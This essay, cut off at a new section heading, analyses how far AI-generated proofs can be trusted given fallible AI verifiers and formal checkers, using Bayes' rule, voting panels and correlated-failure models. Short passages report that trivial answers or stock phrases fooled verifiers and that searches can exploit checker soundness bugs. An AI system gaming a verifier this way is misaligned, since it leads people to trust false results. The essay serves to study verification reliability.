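# Can AI-generated proofs be trusted when every checker is fallible? Single checks, multiple checks and chains of checks compared

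## What it means to check a proof, and how a check can fail

A mathematical proof derives a statement, step by step, from axioms and earlier results. Checking it means making sure that each step follows. For most of the history of mathematics, people did this by reading, so trust in a theorem depended on the attention of its author, one or two referees, and anyone who later used the result.

AI has upset that arrangement, mainly through the volume of proofs it produces. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its system had written in 11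 days. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. People can't read that fast, so other programs now do much of the checking, and those programs have faults too. How far should anyone trust a proof that only fallible programs have checked? Does using several programs, or having one program check another, justify more trust than a single check?

Some mathematicians doubt that we should speak of "trusting" a proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman reports believing computer-verified results but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since Friedman does not know a result to be true before studying it. That is fair, but it applies equally to most theorems that mathematicians take from journals. Authorities differ in how often they are wrong, and we can express this as the probability that a proof is correct given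 that a checker accepted it.

### Written proofs, formal proofs and the programs that check them

Written proofs, the kind found in papers and textbooks, mix ordinary language with formulas and omit whatever a trained reader can supply. A formal proof includes every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition David Hilbert framed about a century ago: a list of statements in a precise symbolic language, where each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones of the forms "A" and "if A, then B". Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it. Mathematicians write formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. The most popular is Lean, whose community library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

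A theorem can have both a written proof and a formal proof, and the two may differ. In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, warn that Lean's acceptance of the translation does not show that the written proof was correct. The AI system may have changed the argument while translating it, because its task was to produce something that Lean accepts.

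*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, argues that producing a proof and checking it should be separate roles, because AI mathematics typically fails by being fluent, plausible and wrong. It cites a test in which researchers gave models false theorems to prove, and the strongest model returned a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. A producer's confidence is therefore poor evidence, and the check has to come from something the producer cannot persuade. Lean is designed to provide such a check. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe it as a small trusted program that checks untrusted proofs, so that nobody has to trust the author. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, meaning code designed to mislead, and recommends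 its strictest procedure for them.

Two kinds of program check proofs. One is the AI verifier, a language model that reads a written proof, or another model's verdict on one, and judges whether it is right. It answers yes or no, or gives a mark, such as a score out of seven. It can assess any argument a person can write down, but its judgment isn't based on fixed rules.

A formal checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. In a proof assistant, a small component called the kernel makes the final decision on whether a proof is accepted. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people turned to such checkers when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026.

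### Two error rates

For a checker that gives a verdict, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs it rejects. Papers often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but in opposite senses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, while *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses "false negative" for accepting an invalid proof.

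Sometimes a check ends without a verdict. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, tried to check the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What an acceptance is worth

The chance that an accepted proof is correct depends on the share of candidate proofs that are correct, as well as on the checker's two error rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct, and that the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 95 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so an accepted proof has a 51% chance of being correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, the same checker accepts nine or ten correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, and the chance falls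 to about 9%.

Bayes' rule states this in general. Let *p* be the share of submitted proofs that are correct (the base rate), *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. Then:

chance that an accepted proof is correct = *p*(1 − *r*) / [ *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* ]

The numerator counts proofs that are correct and accepted, and the denominator adds those that are wrong and accepted. The rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of correct proofs to wrong ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that an acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/*a*. In the example this factor is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9.5 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9.5 to 99. The factor comes from the checker, while the starting odds depend on what produced the proofs and how hard the problems were.

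The two errors also have unequal effects in the formula. If the checker in the example never rejected a correct proof, the factor would rise only from 9.5 to 10. If it accepted 1% of wrong proofs instead of 10%, the factor would rise to 95, and the 51% would become 91%. *Checking the Checkers* reports two pairs of measured rates that illustrate this difference. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A specialized scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The last three columns below are calculated from those rates using Bayes' rule.

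| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | Chance an accepted item is correct, if 500 of 1,000 are | If 100 of 1,000 are | If 10 of 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 5% | 90% | 51% | 9% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% | 22% | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% | 77% | 23% |

The scoring model throws away two correct responses in five, and its acceptances are still worth far more. (The two measured rows come from different test sets, and for AceMath-7B-RM the wrong responses were artificial corruptions, so the table is no ranking of the models.)

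Low base rates are common in practice because people most want automatic checks where correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested an AI verifier on competition proofs, few of which were correct. With two of the three instructions they tried, the verifier accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% and 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter instruction to the same model raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs. They also had GPT-5, then a leading model, judge 48 attempts at two very hard problems, and it accepted seven. None of the 48 was correct, so *p* was zero and, by Bayes' rule, every acceptance was an error.

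The calculation assumes that the false acceptance rate is a fixed property of the checker, the same for any wrong proof from any source. Aksu states that, given whether a proof is correct, the checker's errors must be independent of the producer's. A producer that has learned which wrong proofs a checker accepts will violate this condition. *Checking the Checkers* reports that submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as an answer raised Llama-3-70B's average false acceptance rate to 80.6%. The figure for OpenAI's o1 was 6.0%. An error rate measured on honest mistakes may therefore be a poor estimate of how often a checker accepts wrong proofs that a system has optimized to pass.

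### One check, a repeated check, a panel, a chain

The simplest arrangement is for one checker to examine a proof once, and the next simplest is to run the same checker again. Rerunning a formal checker achieves almost nothing, because the same program should return the same verdict on the same input, even if that verdict is wrong. A rerun can only catch an accident such as a hardware error. A language model's output varies from run to run, so users often collect several judgements and take the majority. This removes some of the noise but not the mistakes the model makes consistently. Mahdavi and colleagues found that taking the majority of five judgements did not fix GPT-5's errors on the hard problems. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* likewise describes ordinary AI verifiers that repeatedly passed the same invalid proofs.

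A panel is several checkers that each examine the same proof, with a rule for combining their verdicts. The panel may accept a proof only if every checker does, which makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common, or it may follow the majority. Lean now comes with a panel of formal checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes a single command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. The hope is that a fault in one program will be absent from the rest.

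In a chain, each checker examines the work or the verdict of the one before it. One AI verifier might write a report on a proof and another might judge the report. Formal checkers can also form a chain. The official Lean kernel has checked a proof that one of the four newer kernels is consistent, and that newer kernel then checks other people's proofs. If a second checker goes back to the proof itself and ignores the first checker's conclusion, the two form a panel rather than a chain, even though they work one after the other. The difference matters because later checkers in a chain can take an earlier error as given.

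### Three questions in one

Whether a proof can be trusted depends on three questions that need different evidence: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the proof establishes that statement, and whether the checker worked properly.

Even a very short statement can be wrong. Buzzard's example in Xena is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for *n* ≥ 3 no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A sound checker will accept no proof of it, so this error would come to light. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. The Lean Language Reference states that Lean can establish that a statement has been proven, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind.

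Written proofs have the same problem. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system's built-in AI verifier approved 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 137 of the 200 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a reading of the problem that missed its point and often made it trivial. The verifier's approval was therefore right for 31.5% of the graded answers if a proof only had to be correct under some reading of the problem, and for 6.5% if it had to solve the intended problem.

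A separate question is whether the checker itself worked. In July 2026, Lean and a second checker both passed a bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, as Lawrence Paulson relates in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Running more kernels is a sensible response to that kind of failure, but it does not help with a wrong statement, because every kernel will process it the same way. With an AI verifier, the last two questions are hard to separate because there is no rulebook for judging whether the model malfunctioned. We can only measure how often it passes wrong proofs.

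## What several independent checks gain, and what they cost

In the worked example, one check with a 10% false acceptance rate and a 5% false rejection rate left an accepted proof with only a 51% chance of being correct. How much adding more checks helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. The arithmetic is simplest when the checkers are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a proof is correct, one checker's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Real checkers often don't meet this condition, so the independent case is a benchmark for comparison rather than a prediction of how they will perform.

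### Three rules for combining verdicts

Suppose that *n* independent checkers each have a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*. If all of them must accept, a wrong proof passes only when every checker errs, which happens with probability *a*ⁿ. A correct proof is rejected if any checker errs, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If one acceptance is enough, the false acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ and the false rejection rate is *r*ⁿ.

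A majority rule falls in between. With three checkers, a wrong proof passes if all three accept it or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The probability is therefore 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³, or 3*a*² − 2*a*³. Similarly, the majority rejects a correct proof with probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

One formula covers all of these rules. It comes from Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, two economists who were studying how organizations approve projects. If a proof needs at least *m* acceptances out of *n*, and each checker accepts it with probability *q*, then:

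chance that the proof passes = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with *j* running from *m* to *n*

Here *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* checkers out of *n*. Setting *q* to *a* gives the panel's false acceptance rate, and setting it to 1 − *r* gives the share of correct proofs that pass.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 proofs. The last column gives the number of checks made if the checkers work one after another and stop once the remaining verdicts can't change the outcome.

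| Rule | Correct proofs that pass (of 100) | Wrong proofs that pass (of 900) | Chance an accepted proof is correct | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 90 | 51% | 1,000 |
| Both of two | 90 | 9 | 91% | 1,185 |
| All of three | 86 | 0.9 | 99% | 1,284 |
| Two of three | 99 | 25 | 80% | 2,172 |
| Four of five | 98 | 0.4 | 99.6% | 2,416 |
| Either of two | nearly 100 | 171 | 37% | 1,815 |
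| Any of three | nearly 100 | 244 | 29% | 2,544 |

Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 9.5. Starting from 1:9, the odds rise to about 9.5:9 after one acceptance, 90:9 after two and 857:9 after three. Each further check also wrongly rejects about five correct proofs. A majority vote of three loses almost no correct proofs, but a wrong proof gets through if just two checks err. Requiring four acceptances out of five lets through fewer wrong proofs than requiring three out of three. It also loses fewer correct ones, because a single mistaken rejection is no longer enough to reject a proof, but it takes nearly twice as many checks.

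### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With two checkers, the strict and lenient rules give different results only when the checkers disagree, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In the example, the checkers disagree on an average of 9.5 correct proofs and 162 wrong ones. Accepting all of these makes sense only if missing a correct proof is at least 17 times as bad as accepting a wrong one. That could be true if the accepted proofs are only leads for a mathematician to examine, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a theorem that other people will build on.

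For larger panels, Sah and Stiglitz show that the best rule is stricter than a majority if two conditions hold. Checkers must be more likely to accept a wrong candidate than to reject a correct one, and wrong candidates must outweigh correct ones when each is weighted by the harm of misjudging it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the example meets both conditions, and the best rule for five checkers is to require four acceptances. A panel should require more acceptances as the proportion of wrong candidates rises.

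If three checkers all examine every proof at once, they run 3,000 checks. If they work in sequence under the strict rule, which requires all three to accept, they run 1,284, because most wrong proofs fail the first check and never reach the second. The lenient rule saves fewer checks, since a wrong proof usually has to go to every checker. Working in sequence also takes longer, and under the strict rule the proofs that pass wait longest.

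If checks were free and truly independent, they could bring both error rates as close to zero as anyone likes. Sah and Stiglitz describe an arrangement in which checkers are split into groups, each group must be unanimous to approve a proof, and approval by any one group is enough. With two pairs of the example's checkers, about 99 correct proofs and 18 wrong ones pass. Replacing each checker with a copy of the whole arrangement, and repeating this, lowers both error rates further, but the number of checks rises rapidly with each repetition.

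### Condorcet's jury

The idea that many fallible judges can outperform one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published an essay on majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This happens because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near 60%, which is a majority.

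Being right more than half the time overall is too weak a requirement for a proof checker. A program that rejected everything would judge 900 of the 1,000 proofs in the example correctly but would be useless. A later version of the theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time in each possible state of the world. For a checker, this means *a* and *r* must both be below one half.

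That condition can easily fail for a subtle error. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of catching the error, independently of the others. A majority of three checks catches it only 22% of the time, which is worse than a single check. If one rejection is enough to reject the proof, three checks catch the error 66% of the time. More generally, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), majority voting makes an acceptance weaker evidence that a proof is correct whenever it multiplies the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones.

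AI verifiers show the same contrast. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with a strict rule that rejects a proof if any check finds an error. Adding checks hardly changed the results under majority voting but steadily improved them under the strict rule. In the most efficient version of the strict rule, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this version raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

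Some of that loss may not be real. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected, and found critical errors in nine and minor errors in another nine. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. A strict rule therefore suits a checker that rarely rejects correct proofs, especially when there are many checks. Huang and colleagues note that some recent systems check each candidate proof 64 times. If 64 independent checks each had the example's 5% false rejection rate, and all had to accept, fewer than four in 100 correct proofs would survive.

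Condorcet would probably have looked for better checkers first. According to Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet repeatedly says that voters' competence matters more than any structural feature of the vote. The example supports this, because one checker that accepted 0.1% of wrong proofs and rejected 5% of correct ones would let through as few wrong proofs as three of the original checkers under the strict rule, and would accept 95 correct proofs instead of 86.

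### The part that counts the votes

Condorcet's theorem takes it for granted that somebody counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, did not. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, he asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his designs runs three copies of a machine on the same input and feeds their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. The organ itself malfunctions with probability ε. If each copy errs independently with probability η, the error rate of the whole is at most:

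ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the majority formula for three checkers. With η at 10%, the error rate is 2.8% if the organ never fails, 3.7% if it fails 1% of the time, and 10.4% if it fails 8% of the time. The last is slightly worse than using a single copy with no vote. Adding copies can't fix this, because the output is never more reliable than the last component that handles it.

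Von Neumann also considered long computations, where the scheme has to work stage after stage. If the organ fails 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%. If it fails at least one time in six, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. His construction also roughly triples the number of parts with each additional stage, so ten stages would take about 59,000 parts. He called this impractical and turned to a different design, in which a large bundle of lines carries each message and no single component decides the result.

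In a panel of proof checkers, the majority organ is whatever collects the verdicts and reports the outcome. A short script doing this job should fail far less often than an AI verifier errs. But formal checkers err so rarely that the script could be the least reliable part of a panel made up of them. A script that mistakes a crash for an acceptance would do so no matter how many checkers it ran. If a language model reads the checkers' reports and issues the final verdict, its failure rate ε could be as large as the checkers' error rates.

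### Why retries wear down a check

The calculations so far cover a single attempt, but an AI system can submit another proof after a rejection. If it submits *k* wrong proofs, and the checker's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, where *a* is the checker's false acceptance rate. For 20 attempts, that chance is 88% if the rate is 10%, and 2% if the rate is 0.1%.

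When the result is small, it is close to *k* times *a*. A check that is good enough for one proof can therefore fail badly as the filter for a large search. Keeping the chance of a false success to 1% over a million wrong attempts requires a false acceptance rate of about one in 100 million. Eight independent checkers, each with a 10% false acceptance rate, would achieve this if all had to accept, but with the example's false rejection rate they would also reject a third of the correct proofs.

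The formula is only a rough guide, since attempts are rarely independent. Twenty variations on one bad argument may all fail or all pass, and a system that learns from its rejections can get a bad proof accepted much more often than chance would predict. With a formal checker, once a search has found a soundness bug, a fault that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement, it can exploit that bug every time, so the probability of error per attempt isn't really fixed.

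What happens when some of the attempts are correct? Iyengar derives the chance that a search ends with a correct proof if it may make *N* attempts at one problem and submits one of those that the checker accepted, chosen at random:

chance of a correct result = (chance that an accepted attempt is correct) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

Here *s* is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. If 10% of attempts are correct, the example's checker accepts 18.5% of them, and 51% of those it accepts are correct. The chance of ending with a correct accepted proof is 9.5% with one attempt, 33% with five and about 50% with 20, and it never exceeds 51%. The chance of ending with a wrong proof rises from 9% with one attempt to 48% with 20. More attempts make the search more likely to return a proof, but the proof it returns is still correct only 51% of the time.

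Earlier rejected attempts can make an accepted proof less trustworthy when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half of the problems and is always wrong on the other half. With the same checker, a proof accepted on the first attempt has a 76% chance of being correct. One accepted on the tenth attempt, after nine rejections, has a chance of about 1.5%, because nine rejections in a row almost never happen on the easier problems. Anyone who publishes a machine-found proof based on a fallible check should therefore say how many attempts came before it.

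In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in computer code. They let models make up to 200 attempts at each programming task, used a limited set of tests as the checker, and then ran a larger set to find wrong programs that had passed. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mainly from hard tasks and were more often wrong. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. When the assumed harm was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Those models are long out of date, but any false acceptance rate above zero still puts a ceiling on accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues exempt formal proof checkers, which they treat as never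 accepting a wrong proof, but two such checkers accepted a bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

One way to limit the damage is to keep a checker outside the search. Suppose that a system submits up to 20 attempts, all wrong, to a checker that accepts 10% of wrong proofs. The first attempt to pass goes to a second, independent checker with the same rate, and the search ends whatever the result. The chance that a wrong proof passes both checks is about 9%. If the system can instead use its remaining attempts after a failure at the second check, the chance rises to 18%.

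## When different checkers make the same mistakes

The argument for using several checkers assumes that each checker catches most wrong proofs, that their errors are conditionally independent, and that a proof passes only if every checker accepts it. If all three assumptions hold, a few checks let through almost no wrong proofs. We can measure how often each checker catches wrong proofs and choose the rule for combining verdicts. Independence is harder to establish, and people usually defend it by pointing out that different teams built the checkers.

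Building checkers separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, observe that early advocates of redundant software gave little thought to how separate development would produce independent failures. If two checkers miss exactly the same wrong proofs, using both catches no more wrong proofs than using one, even if different people wrote the checkers.

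### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence premise in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

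Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when the expected number was less than one.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line but handled only one of the two angles (0° and 180°) at which this happens. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly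 similar answers.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once. Results varied widely around these averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

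Most of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students. Knight and Leveson quote it at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process rather than proper N-version programming, because the student programmers followed no prescribed development method, the acceptance test was too small, and the six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. A later UCLA experiment with stricter rules had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its programmers removed before acceptance.

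Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided. The longer UCLA specification also told programmers which algorithms to use, and this would tend to make their programs more alike. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities had used methods close to UCLA's, and its team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

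A stricter process may well reduce the number of shared faults, as the critics said. But they had no evidence that it makes failures independent, and the NASA result is evidence that it doesn't. Knight and Leveson limited their own claim to one small program and did not imply that N-version programming never works.

### Why separately built checkers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers don't copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Their model applies equally well with checkers in place of programs and wrong proofs in place of inputs.

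Imagine all the checkers that people might build by a given method. For a particular wrong proof *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those checkers that would miss the error. This is the difficulty of *x*. If we pick one checker at random, its chance of missing a randomly chosen wrong proof is the average difficulty, μ. Now pick two checkers separately. On the proof *x*, the chance that both miss is θ(*x*)², because the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. To get the overall rate we average θ(*x*)² over all wrong proofs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

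chance that both checkers miss = μ² + variance of θ

If the two checkers failed independently, the probability that both miss a wrong proof would be μ², without the variance term. The variance is positive unless every wrong proof is equally hard to catch, so two checkers built by the same method will, on average, miss the same proofs more often than independence predicts, even if their builders worked separately.

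Suppose that 90% of wrong proofs are easy to catch, so a checker misses them with probability 0.01, and the other 10% contain a subtle error that a checker misses half the time. One checker misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, of wrong proofs. Two checkers both miss 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%, which is seven times the 0.35% expected if their misses were independent. The first checker removes nearly all the easy cases, so proofs with subtle errors make up 10% of the wrong proofs it receives but 85% of those it passes. The second checker misses 42.5% of the wrong proofs that the first one passes.

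After that, each additional checker only halves the share of wrong proofs that still get through. The table compares this example with two other cases. In one, the checkers' errors are independent. In the other, 2.4% of wrong proofs get past every checker of this type, and a checker misses each remaining wrong proof with probability 0.036. A single checker misses 5.9% of wrong proofs in all three cases.

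| Checkers, all of which must accept | Wrong proofs that pass if errors are independent | If 10% of wrong proofs are hard | If 2.4% get past every checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | practically none | 0.01% | 2.4% |

The last two columns agree for two checkers but differ by a factor of about 240 for ten, so we can't infer from a test on pairs of checkers what a large panel would achieve. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which studies AI verifiers used one after another, calls the limit in the last column a blind-spot ceiling.

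If the checkers never reject a correct proof, the first acceptance in the hard-proof example multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 17, the second by 2.4, and each later one by about 2. If the checkers' errors were independent, every acceptance would multiply the odds by 17.

Majority voting does even worse here. A proof with a hard-to-catch error has a 50% chance of passing whether it faces one checker or a majority vote of three or 101. Voting removes the easy errors, but these were already rare among the accepted proofs, so the share of wrong proofs that pass falls only from 5.9% to 5.0%, and adding more checkers doesn't lower it further.

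Shared difficulty has one benefit, which is that the strict rule rejects fewer correct proofs when the checkers struggle with the same ones. In the earlier example, three independent checkers passed 86% of correct proofs under this rule. If their rejections all fell on the same tenth of correct proofs, and each checker rejected those half the time, 91% would pass.

Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations show that even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the aim is very high reliability. In one, the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

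These results are averages over all the checkers that a method might produce. A particular pair could happen to make mistakes on entirely different proofs, but we would have to test that pair to find out.

### Checkers that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, and μ_A and μ_B are their averages, then:

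chance that both checkers miss = μ_A μ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if proofs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer errors than it would if the two methods erred independently. Suppose that A misses half of the errors in one tenth of the wrong proofs, that B misses half in a different tenth, and that each misses 1% of everything else. Each still misses 5.9% alone, but together they miss only 0.11%, which is about a third of the rate under independence and less than a twentieth of the rate for two checkers of type A.

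A second checker can be a good partner for A even if it is weak on its own. If it misses 40% of wrong proofs, whether they are easy or hard for A, the covariance is zero and the pair misses 0.059 × 0.40, or 2.4%. This is slightly better than pairing A with another checker of its own type, even though that checker alone misses only 5.9%. If the second checker missed 50% of all wrong proofs, another A would be the better choice.

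A formal checker and an AI verifier, or two AI verifiers with different training, would fail together less often than independent checkers only if the covariance between their failures were negative. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller compared the programs from the two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive. It is safer to conclude only that if two methods are equally good on average, and all their programs must fail for the system to fail, mixing the methods is at least as good as using one of them twice. Even this can be false with majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that one can construct examples in which three different methods do worse than one.

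Checkers written by different people can still fail on the same proof, as when two separate formal checkers accepted the bogus Collatz refutation. A checker that might have no faults is different, because it may have no difficult cases in common with other checkers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The rate at which two checkers agree is a poor measure of how much their mistakes overlap, because good checkers agree mostly when both are right. Two independent checkers that are each right about 90% of proofs will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. If two checkers with the same accuracy agree only slightly more often, on 90% of proofs, they are both wrong on 5%, which is five times the rate for independent checkers.

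Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here "agreement" means both checkers are right or both are wrong, and the agreement expected by chance is calculated from their accuracies. In the example, the result is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Zero means the checkers agree as often as independent ones would, and one means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probability a model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement.

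Overlap between proof checkers' mistakes should be measured separately on wrong proofs, where it determines how many a panel accepts, and on correct proofs, where it determines how many the panel rejects.

Another common measure converts overlap into an effective number of judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average pairwise correlation ρ, averaging their votes removes as much noise as averaging this number of independent votes:

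*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.39, no panel is worth more than 2.6 independent judges. That limit is a useful warning, but it doesn't tell us how often all the judges will be wrong together. The panels in the last two columns of the table above have the same average error rate and correlation (0.39), so the formula gives them the same effective number of checkers, 2.2 for a panel of ten. Yet one panel passes 0.01% of wrong proofs and the other passes 2.4%. Eckhardt and Lee already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

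### How much language models overlap

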